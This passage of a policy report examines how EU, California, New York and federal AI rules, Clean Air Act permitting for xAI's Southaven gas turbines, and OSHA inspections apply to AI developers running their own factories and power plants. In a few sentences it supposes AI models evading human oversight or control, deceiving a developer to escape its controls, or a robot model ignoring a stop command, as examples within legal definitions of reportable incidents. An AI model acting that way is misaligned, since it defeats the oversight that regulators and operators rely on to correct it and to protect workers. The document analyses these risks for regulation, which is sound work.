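A developer might also describe its factory as a laboratory, since every shift produces data for training the next model. The Act exempts research, testing and development only until a system goes into service. Another exemption covers systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", but a factory that also makes goods has a second purpose. Recital 25 also states that systems for product-oriented research fall under the Act once they are in service.

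Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production. By analogy, using an AI model on a production line would not count as scientific research. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data-protection law does not use scale to define scientific research.

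### What the 2026 amendments changed for robots

If the Act's rules for general-purpose models cover a model used only in its developer's own plants, the developer must already keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with SpaceX's 2025 revenue, 3% would be about $560 million.

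Kwon and Casper warn that the AI Office may still learn little about an internal model. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, requires a detailed report when a company places a model on the market. For an unreleased model, they expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This seems to conflict with their own view of recital 97, because if using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

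The Act has heavier duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Lawmakers originally meant these duties to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery from August 2027. In July 2026 they changed this with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), under which most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, a separate law on machine safety, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the change spares manufacturers from complying with two overlapping sets of rules. If the Commission does this properly, the protection should be about the same, but it will arrive a year later than planned.

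The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component". AI that a company uses solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that decides when to reorder screws would normally be excluded, but a model that controls a heavy robot arm near people should count as a safety component, even if the company installed it only to raise output.

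An amendment that fits the integrated company almost exactly now gives the AI Office sole authority over a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or group of companies, develops both. This authority includes the company's own use of the system, so one regulator can follow the technology from the model to its use. The office's inspectors can enter premises, copy records, question staff, order the company to give them access to the AI, and impose daily penalties for refusal.

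However, the EU made an exception for AI in machinery and other products that have their own safety laws. In the German plant, national authorities would supervise the robots, while the AI Office would supervise the model and software such as a shift scheduler. The scheduler could count as high-risk because it concerns employment, but the amendments postponed the rules for such software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If the company starts using the scheduler before then, the rules won't apply unless it later changes the design significantly.

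### California: reports on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places duties on developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

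That revenue figure includes affiliates, meaning companies under the same control. A young AI laboratory with few customers can therefore count as large, and face stricter rules than it would alone, if its parent sells rockets or cars.

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a developer that uses a model only in its own plants doesn't have to publish the transparency report required at release. But a large developer still has duties that apply to internal use. It must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight, and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, about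 every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A robot line that breaks one worker's arm every month would fall far short of this threshold.

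The threshold for incident reports is lower. A developer must report within 15 days if loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, so one injured worker can be enough. If it discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But it is unclear when a factory accident counts as "loss of control". A model ignoring a command to stop would surely qualify, but if an update makes a robot arm swing ten centimetres too far, the company could plausibly call it an ordinary malfunction. Cyber incidents that injure no one may not be reportable. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and thereby raised the risk of catastrophe.

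The public sees very little of this, because the law exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The state can share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other suitable agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature describes a yearly public report, starting in 2027, that gives anonymized, combined figures on incidents. The published framework is more informative, although the developer can black out trade secrets and security details.

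SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But according to Kwon and Casper, the protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. That would include a safety researcher at headquarters but probably not a technician who sees a robot misbehave. California's older whistleblower law gives the technician some cover, because it protects other employees who report suspected violations of law to a public body, but a model can behave alarmingly without the company breaking any law.

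A violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, about what SpaceX took in every half hour in 2025, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The law also blocks cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city council can't adopt such rules to protect a plant's neighbours.

### New York and the federal challenge

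New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53, mostly because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on it. When Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she objected that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states require identical risk frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

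New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in ways that matter for internal models. Kwon and Casper report that New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose a critical incident, while California gives them 15 days. Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew the registration every two years. California has no such register. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adds that private parties cannot sue.

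The New York law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A robot plant elsewhere would not bring a model under the law, but engineers working on that model in Manhattan might.

The federal government could still displace both state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. In the order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. But only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state law, and New York finalised its law three months later. New York's new oversight office may also accept federal rules in place of its own incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

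A federal replacement would not necessarily cover internal use any better. Kwon and Casper examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than either state can get. But its main sanction is to bar developers that don't comply from deploying a model, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not affect a developer that never released its model.

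### Three gaps that a factory makes wider

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps shared by the EU rules, both state laws and the federal bill. They wrote in January 2026, before the final text of New York's law and the EU amendments, but neither change closes any of the gaps.

The most obvious gap in these laws is their unclear scope. California's and New York's both refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it. They don't specify whether a model that runs one production line for a week counts, or whether it matters if the plant would stop without it. The developer can decide such questions for itself, at least until a regulator objects. The EU has firmer definitions, but the untested exceptions described above leave room for argument.

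Another gap arises because lawmakers designed most compliance checks for products released in versions, while a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and goes through daily fine-tuning and new tool connections in February. By March it may be able to do things that nobody assessed, even though no single change was big enough to require a new report. Under the EU code of practice, developers reassess a model when they have reason to believe that changes have materially undermined their safety case. In California and New York, each developer writes its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. In a factory the machines change as well, so a model that was harmless with a soft gripper may become dangerous after someone attaches a cutting tool.

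The third gap is that regulators lack information. They can demand documents about a model only if they know it exists, and they may not find out until they have the documents. New York's register lists developers but not the internal models they run. The quarterly summaries that both states require include the company's conclusions but not the test data behind them, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check those conclusions. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

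Suppliers and workers at a developer's own factory know part of what happens there, so the claim that internal deployment generates no outside signals is too broad. It may be true of a model that helps programmers.

Lawmakers also had decent reasons to leave some of these gaps. Developers have legitimate trade secrets, and a strict rule on internal use could force researchers to file paperwork for every experiment. Kwon and Casper accept both points. But these are better reasons for keeping reports confidential and exempting small experiments than for leaving a working factory uncovered.

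### One model in three plants

Suppose an American developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations and never releases it. The model controls robots in the company's own plants in California, Texas and Germany, and the plants make goods for sale.

| Plant | Duties that apply to the AI | Who receives the reports | What the public sees |
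|---|---|---|---|
| California | Risk framework, regular summaries on internal use, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable safety authority in an emergency | The framework, with redactions, and combined yearly figures from 2027 |
| Texas | No comparable state duties, but California's probably extend to this plant | Office of Emergency Services in California | The same California documents |
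| Germany | Probably the EU's model rules, plus machinery law for the robots, with added AI requirements by August 2028 | AI Office for the model, national authorities for the robots | A summary of the training data |

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It mostly bans building or using AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging crime or discriminating unlawfully. The attorney general can demand information after a complaint, but developers don't have to file regular reports on catastrophic risk.

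The Texas plant may still appear in reports to California. SB 53 requires summaries on internal use of the developer's models, and its wording does not limit this to use inside the state. A company with a plant in California would find it hard to argue that the state has no authority over it, although it could claim that California is trying to regulate activity in Texas. That claim would be much stronger if the developer had no presence in California.

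Suppose an update makes a robot ignore a stop command and crush a worker's hand. If this happens in California, the company should report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days as loss of control causing injury. By the same reading, it should report a Texas accident to that office too. In Germany, if the model rules apply, a serious injury could also require a report to the AI Office. None of these AI laws requires the company to tell the neighbours or the press. Ordinary rules on reporting accidents to workplace regulators apply separately, whether or not AI was involved.

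The developer could also avoid much of this by using its large model to train a smaller one that only runs robots. SB 53 covers models that are general-purpose and above the computing threshold, and a small specialist model may be neither. The EU's rules for general-purpose models might not apply either. The German robots would still have to meet machinery law, because that depends on what the machine can do to people, not on how much computing was used to train its model. In Texas, the company would then have no frontier-model reports to file about the robots.

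## What happened when xAI built its own power plants?

Air-pollution law applies to a power plant whatever its owner does with the electricity. A developer below every threshold in the AI laws still needs a permit before it builds a large gas plant, and neighbours can sue if it doesn't get one. xAI's plants in and near Memphis are the best-documented test of how well the law works when an AI developer supplies its own power. Outsiders found the turbines with little trouble but have had a much harder time getting anyone to act on what they found, and no court has yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

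### Counting turbines from the air

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 2024, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. The grid could not deliver enough power at once, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In January 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 of them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, then arranged a flight over the site, and the photographs it published that spring showed 35. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were running and that the others were in storage.

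Thermal images contradicted the mayor by showing that at least 33 of the turbines were hot. A working gas turbine blows out exhaust at several hundred degrees, so it is easy to tell from an idle one. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. By then more than 30 had powered the site for over a year, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

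That same month xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles away. It built a larger gas plant there for a second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, later sued over the plant, and its *Complaint* (2026) compares what xAI's consultants told the state regulator with what cameras recorded. The consultants reported three turbines in mid-August and a plan for 18 by 10 September. An aerial photograph on 31 October showed 18. In December the consultants announced nine more, and by 3 January 2026 images showed 27.

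In Southaven, the outsiders' counts matched the company's own. The pictures were still useful because the consultants had given their numbers to the regulator by email, not in a public permit application. Thermal images also capture only the moment they are taken. Those from 31 October showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running, but not how many ran the day before or after.

Neighbours could hear the plant. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile away, wore earplugs to sleep. Other residents have brought a separate proposed class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

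### What a permit would have required

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. In areas that officially meet the limits, including Southaven, a company needs a permit before it builds anything that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant.

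To get the permit, the company has to show with computer models that the plant won't push pollution in the surrounding air over the limits. It must also install what the law calls the best available control technology, which the regulator determines case by case, taking cost into account. The public can read the application and comment on it before the regulator decides.

The threshold applies to what a plant could emit in a year, not what it has emitted so far. The NAACP alleges that the 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. That is nearly seven times the threshold. The NAACP also estimates that the turbines could emit 19 tons a year of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, and separate rules on toxic pollutants apply from 10 tons a year.

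The 495-megawatt figure is fairly reliable because it is the sum of the capacities of the individual turbine models. The emissions figures are the plaintiffs' estimates, which they call conservative. A permit application would have included xAI's own figures, and federal turbine standards would have required regular emissions tests and continuous monitoring. Without a permit, the public lacked the emissions controls and much of the data needed to judge whether they were necessary.

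xAI did install some controls. According to the complaint, the 14 smaller turbines have selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia and a catalyst turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The 13 larger ones inject water, which cools the flame so that less of the pollutant forms. The NAACP's objection is that no regulator ever determined whether this was the best available technology for a plant of this size.

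### How a power plant became "mobile"

Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about the plan on 25 July 2025. MDEQ (2025) replied four days later that it understood the turbines to be "mobile", because each would stay attached to a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", because each would remain on the site for less than twelve months. xAI needed no permit as long as both conditions held. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

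Mississippi's plan exempts "mobile sources", which normally means cars, trucks, trains and construction equipment that have to meet separate federal rules. The NAACP argues that a mobile source is one that pollutes while it moves. Federal standards treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle to make it portable. The plan's fifteen exemptions don't include one for temporary equipment.

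The plaintiffs say each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers end to end, according to an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. They add in their complaint that the turbines stand on concrete pads and that some have exhaust stacks as tall as a three-storey building. Such a plant seems mobile only in the sense that it was transported to the site. But xAI had asked the responsible regulator, as we would want a company to do, and received a written answer.

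In January 2026 the EPA issued new turbine standards. According to the NAACP's comments to the state, the agency confirmed that temporary turbines need a permit before construction. Nearly two weeks later, a journalist from the news site Floodlight filmed the Southaven turbines with a thermal drone. The footage, which appears in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, shows them still running. Earthjustice is an environmental law organisation that, with the Southern Environmental Law Center, represents the NAACP. MDEQ continued to classify the turbines as "temporary-mobile", the Mississippi Free Press reported.

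In March, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for the site. This time the public got a hearing and a comment period. The NAACP objected that the draft permit did not mention the 27 turbines xAI had already installed. Under the state's rules, a new permit doesn't excuse earlier violations, so the dispute over those turbines continued.

Meanwhile the temporary plant kept growing. The NAACP counted 33 turbines in May. In June the plaintiffs' lawyers reported 24 more, according to Hardiman's *SpaceX adds more turbines as court fight continues* (2026). The Memphis Flyer reported that there were 69 when the company announced it would start removing them. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about three times the estimate in the original complaint.

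On 30 July 2026, just before the first turbines reached their twelve-month limit, MDEQ and the company agreed on a retirement schedule. Most must stop within a year of arriving, but MDEQ used its discretion to let 13 of the smaller ones run until 31 December as "mobile sources", on the grounds that they can meet the emission limits in the permanent plant's permit. Three of them can run for up to five months past the original deadline, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The company said all the mobile turbines would be off the site by July 2027, Benzinga reported in *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis* (2026).

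Unlike the 2025 letter, the agreement has enforceable dates. But MDEQ had set two conditions for the exemption, and it waived one of them for 13 turbines when the time ran out.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

By then the dispute was in federal court. The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue violators in what are called citizen suits. For most violations, they must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the EPA. If the state or the EPA is already pursuing the violation in court, the private suit generally can't go ahead. The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026. Neither the state nor the EPA took action against xAI, and the NAACP sued 60 days later, on 14 April.

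The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, to order better pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day. The money would go to the US Treasury, not to the neighbours, and penalties of this size may not deter a company as rich as SpaceX. In May the NAACP also requested a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued.

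A company that owns its whole supply chain can still divide it among several legal entities. MZX Tech, a Wyoming subsidiary of xAI, owned the land and the plant. To hold xAI responsible too, the NAACP had to argue that xAI helped to operate the plant. Its evidence includes the emails from Mayo, who wrote to the regulator on behalf of xAI and was also an authorised signatory of MZX Tech.

xAI denies that it has harmed anyone's air. In an appeals-court filing, xAI and MZX Tech argued that the Southaven and Memphis area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that monitoring and expert modelling show the turbines have not caused violations. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes their description of the turbines as "truly temporary" and reports that they had already removed nearly a dozen.

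The NAACP agrees about the official designation but alleges that monitors have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. Both could be right, because an official designation can lag behind the measurements. High readings would not show how much of the ozone came from xAI's turbines, because monitors measure the combined effect of traffic, factories, weather and other factors. This is one reason the law requires modelling before construction.

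Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves supported xAI by telling the court that its $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers, according to Our Tupelo. The state also argues that the lawsuit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment, as Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*. This argument has some merit, because a company that follows its regulator's written advice could still face penalties if a private group reads the law differently. But Congress created citizen suits partly for cases in which regulators decline to act, so it must have expected some of these disagreements.

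### National security as a defence

On 15 June 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that turning off the turbines would endanger national security by cutting power to AI that supports military operations. Grok is one of only four AI models the government relies on for critical work on top-secret networks, according to The Next Web's *The US government is defending xAI’s polluting turbines*.

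The Justice Department had initially left out the EPA but corrected this in July, Kanu and Wittenberg reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (2026). This was awkward for the EPA because its administrator was now supporting a request to end a lawsuit about turbines without permits, while the plaintiffs said the EPA's own rule had confirmed in January that temporary turbines need them.

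The Justice Department's main legal argument was that a private citizen can't continue to enforce a federal law after the government objects, because Article II of the US Constitution gives executive power to the president. The department did not argue that xAI had complied with the Clean Air Act. If courts accepted the constitutional argument, the government could end any citizen suit under the Act that it disliked, including suits against companies that have nothing to do with AI.

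In September the government appealed because Judge Debra Brown had not yet issued a written decision on its request. On 12 October xAI told the appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict, and that Grok would "effectively cease to function" if the turbines stopped. In a filing on 23 October, the government quoted a declaration that Grok had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports.

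In June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, warned about what it would mean for the military if xAI could not keep improving Grok. Losing those improvements could be serious over months or years, but it is different from Grok switching off. Latitude Media reports that xAI brought in the turbines to supplement a grid connection, so at least some computing could presumably continue without them. A court could also protect military use in other ways, such as by giving xAI time to move that work elsewhere. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*, dismissed the security argument as a pretext for protecting wealthy technology companies. The military may well rely on Grok, but that doesn't mean it needs these particular turbines to run without permits.

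### What the judge decided in October

On 19 October Judge Brown ruled that the EPA's administrator could not end the lawsuit alone, because the Clean Air Act gives the administrator a right to intervene in a case but not to dismiss it. She also found that the government had appealed too early, and the appeals court refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

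On 30 October she rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue, that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan, and that citizen suits are constitutional. She reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue for themselves and over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). This seems to undercut the government's constitutional argument as well as xAI's.

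Brown acknowledged that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the court did not have to follow that view (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The letter may still help xAI if the court considers penalties, because the Clean Air Act requires judges to consider a violator's good-faith efforts to comply.

The ruling on "mobile sources" removes what had been xAI's main defence. But when a company asks a judge to dismiss a case this early, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the NAACP still has to prove what xAI installed, what the turbines could emit and who operated them. The number of turbines is probably the easiest part to prove, given the consultants' emails and the photographs. Neither of the October decisions ordered xAI to turn anything off, and Earthjustice's list of developments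 in the case showed no further ruling as of late November.

The retirement schedule may therefore matter more to the neighbours than the lawsuit does. If the company keeps to it, the last temporary turbines will leave Southaven in July 2027, almost two years after the first arrived. A court could still impose penalties after that, but it couldn't undo the pollution, and an order to stop the turbines would have little effect by then.

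### What changed because xAI owned the plant

A data centre that buys electricity from a utility leaves more public records. In most US states a commission sets the utility's rates in public proceedings, where consumer groups can examine the evidence and question witnesses. If the utility needs a new power plant for a large customer, it often has to justify that plant to the commission too. Memphis gets its power from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, whose own board sets rates instead of a state commission. The board also makes such decisions in public, and in November 2024 it voted to approve xAI's request for 150 megawatts for Colossus 1.

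The Southaven turbines had more than three times that capacity by the end of 2025. The project began with a four-day exchange between one executive and one agency. No utility had to forecast the demand, defend the cost or explain where the power would come from. Outsiders had to work out what had been built from photographs and emails.

Buying power from a utility has limits as a form of oversight too. Utilities often ask commissions to keep their contracts with large customers confidential. Public rate cases are mainly about who pays, and Reeves has a point that other customers have less to fear when a developer pays for its own plant. The air permit, not the rate case, is meant to protect neighbours who breathe the exhaust. A utility that built the same plant would also have needed that permit. It might have tried the same argument about trailers, so we can't blame the exemption on integration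 alone.

Integration probably had a larger effect on what was at stake in court. When a utility has to shut down an illegal plant, it can usually draw on other plants, and its customers may never notice. xAI's turbines served its own data centre, so xAI could argue that a ruling on air permits would also decide whether Grok kept working. This argument becomes more persuasive the more a developer's model depends on one power source, even though the developer chose that arrangement.

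But owning the plant also made xAI answerable under a law that would otherwise hardly have applied to it. If a utility had run the turbines, the neighbours would have sued the utility, and xAI would have been just a customer. Instead, xAI had to defend itself in open court against the neighbours, who could sue without knowing anything about AI or waiting for a regulator to agree with them.

### How little the exhaust reveals about the AI

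The turbines' capacity gives a rough idea of how much computing xAI could run. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as in the earlier example, 495 megawatts would power about 330,000 chips. The real number could be lower, because some turbines may be spares, or higher, because the data centre also has grid power.

Even an exact number would not show what the chips were doing, because a turbine produces the same pollution whether the data centre is training a new model, answering students' questions or choosing military targets. It isn't obvious whose model is running either. According to Bot Mutiny, xAI told the appeals court that its Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

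A pollution permit would not have let outsiders answer these questions either. An inspector could have checked every exhaust stack in Southaven without learning that the military used Grok to select targets. xAI and the Pentagon volunteered that information to the court because they wanted the turbines to keep running. They chose which uses to describe, and the court could decide whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit without checking that the descriptions were accurate.

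## Can workplace and machine safety regulators inspect developer-run factories and robots?

Unlike pollution inspectors, who can do their whole job without examining the AI, workplace safety inspectors have to consider it, because a model that moves a heavy arm is part of a machine that can hurt someone. In the United States, these inspectors work for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or for state agencies that enforce equivalent rules. California has its own agency, Cal/OSHA, but Texas doesn't, so federal inspectors would be responsible for Terafab.

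OSHA's *Robotics* states that no OSHA standard is specific to robots, so inspectors use older rules that apply to any machine. Machine-guarding rules require employers to keep workers away from dangerous moving parts, and lockout rules require them to cut the power before anyone repairs a machine. Where no specific rule fits, inspectors can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA must then show that the company or its industry knew about the hazard and that there was a workable way to reduce it. This can be difficult with a new kind of robot, although a company's own test results could prove that it knew about the hazard.

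Chip factories also use toxic and explosive gases. If a plant holds more than a set amount, such as 100 pounds of arsine, OSHA's process-safety rule requires the company to analyse what could go wrong, audit itself every three years, and follow a written procedure before changing the technology or equipment. The change procedure would suit a factory whose AI model changes every week, but the rule covers hazardous chemicals, not robot arms, and generally exempts natural gas that a site burns only as fuel.

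### Getting into the plant

In September 1975, an OSHA inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. No one had complained about the business and the inspector had no warrant, so the owner refused. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the owner in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), holding that an OSHA inspector needs either the employer's consent or a warrant.

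The warrant is fairly easy to get. OSHA can obtain one without evidence of a violation by showing that it chose the workplace under a neutral plan, such as one based on the number of workers in each industry. It can also apply without warning the company. A developer that turned an inspector away would gain some time but probably couldn't keep OSHA out. The warrant requirement gives the company some protection against officials who want to harass it.

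Mines have less protection from warrantless inspections. Federal inspectors must visit each underground mine at least four times a year and each surface mine at least twice, without notice or a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this system in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) because mining had a notorious safety record and the law set how often inspectors would come, so mine owners knew what to expect.

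Congress could try to write a similar law for factories run by AI developers. The Court said in *Dewey* that an industry doesn't need a long history of regulation to qualify. But these factories don't have mining's accident record, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four industries where it had accepted inspections without a warrant: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. Frequent inspections also require enough staff, and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, says the mine safety agency has too few inspectors to make the visits the law requires, Common Dreams reports.

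OSHA's authority has another limit, which will matter more as robots replace people. Its inspectors may enter places "where work is performed by an employee". A completely unstaffed plant might fall outside that definition, but nearly every plant has technicians, and they do some of the most dangerous work. Swedish and Japanese studies cited in OSHA's technical manual found that many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, not normal operation. The larger problem is that a plant with few workers has few witnesses who can tell inspectors about a near miss, either in a private interview or by reporting it themselves, which doesn't require a warrant.

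### What an inspector can ask about software

In its technical manual, written partly for its own inspectors, OSHA tells them to obtain a robot's risk assessment before evaluating the robot. The assessment lists the tasks the robot does, how it could injure someone at each step, and what the company has done to prevent this. Inspectors can then compare the assessment with the machine. Some protections are easy to see, such as fences and light beams that stop the robot when someone crosses them. Others are inside the controller, including limits on speed, force and where the arm can go, so someone has to call up the settings on a display.

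The manual also recommends checksums, short codes that a computer calculates from the safety settings. If someone raises the robot's speed limit, the code changes, so an inspector who wrote down the old code can detect the change without understanding how the robot's software works.

But a checksum of the safety settings doesn't cover the AI model. A developer could replace the model that decides how an arm moves, and the checksum would stay the same as long as the speed and force limits did. That is fine if the limits work independently of the model. If an update would make the arm exceed a limit, the safety controller should stop it. The inspector would learn that the limits were in place, but not what the update did.

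To find out why a model behaved as it did, OSHA would need the developer's records. In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that inspectors could examine any records directly related to an inspection without a warrant. A warrant can list particular records, and OSHA can also subpoena documents and testimony. But it has to know what to ask for, and it has only six months after a violation to issue a citation. Inspectors can get help with unfamiliar equipment from specialists in Salt Lake City, but six months would probably not be enough for them to explain a large model's behavior, particularly if the developer had replaced the model several times since.

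### Few inspectors, and what their visits achieve

The United States had 1,651 workplace safety inspectors, 618 of them federal, for about 12 million workplaces in the 2025 fiscal year, according to AFL-CIO figures in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. Federal OSHA had enough inspectors to visit each workplace it covers once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. The Labor Department's inspector general reported a higher federal count of 736 in June 2025, down from 846 in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026).

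OSHA inspections also fell, from 29,229 between April and September 2024 to 23,531 in the same months of 2025, according to internal statistics in a letter by six senators. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) cites these figures. OSHA's head replied to the senators that the agency aimed to fill 180 vacant inspector posts, according to Mondaq.

OSHA would probably inspect a very large factory more often than the average of once every 191 years. It doesn't choose workplaces evenly, and a plant with thousands of workers will produce complaints and injury reports that prompt inspections. But a visit every year or two would still be rare compared with weekly software updates.

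There is good evidence that inspections prevent some injuries. Cal/OSHA had picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which allowed a fair comparison. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs (Levine, 2012, testimony to Congress). The researchers found no harm to sales, jobs or the companies' survival.

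A later study of federal inspections was much larger but found a smaller effect. The same three researchers used a lottery that OSHA ran between 2001 and 2010 to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Over four years, being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries that required days off work, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The true effect may be somewhat larger, because OSHA never inspected a fifth of the chosen workplaces and did inspect about a quarter of those not chosen within three years. Among the workplaces that OSHA did visit, each inspection prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries at a cost of about $3,400.

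Publicity may achieve more than an inspection alone. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared what happened around workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff, which were similar except that OSHA publicised only the first group. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to get the same improvement, and found signs that employers worried about how their workers would react.

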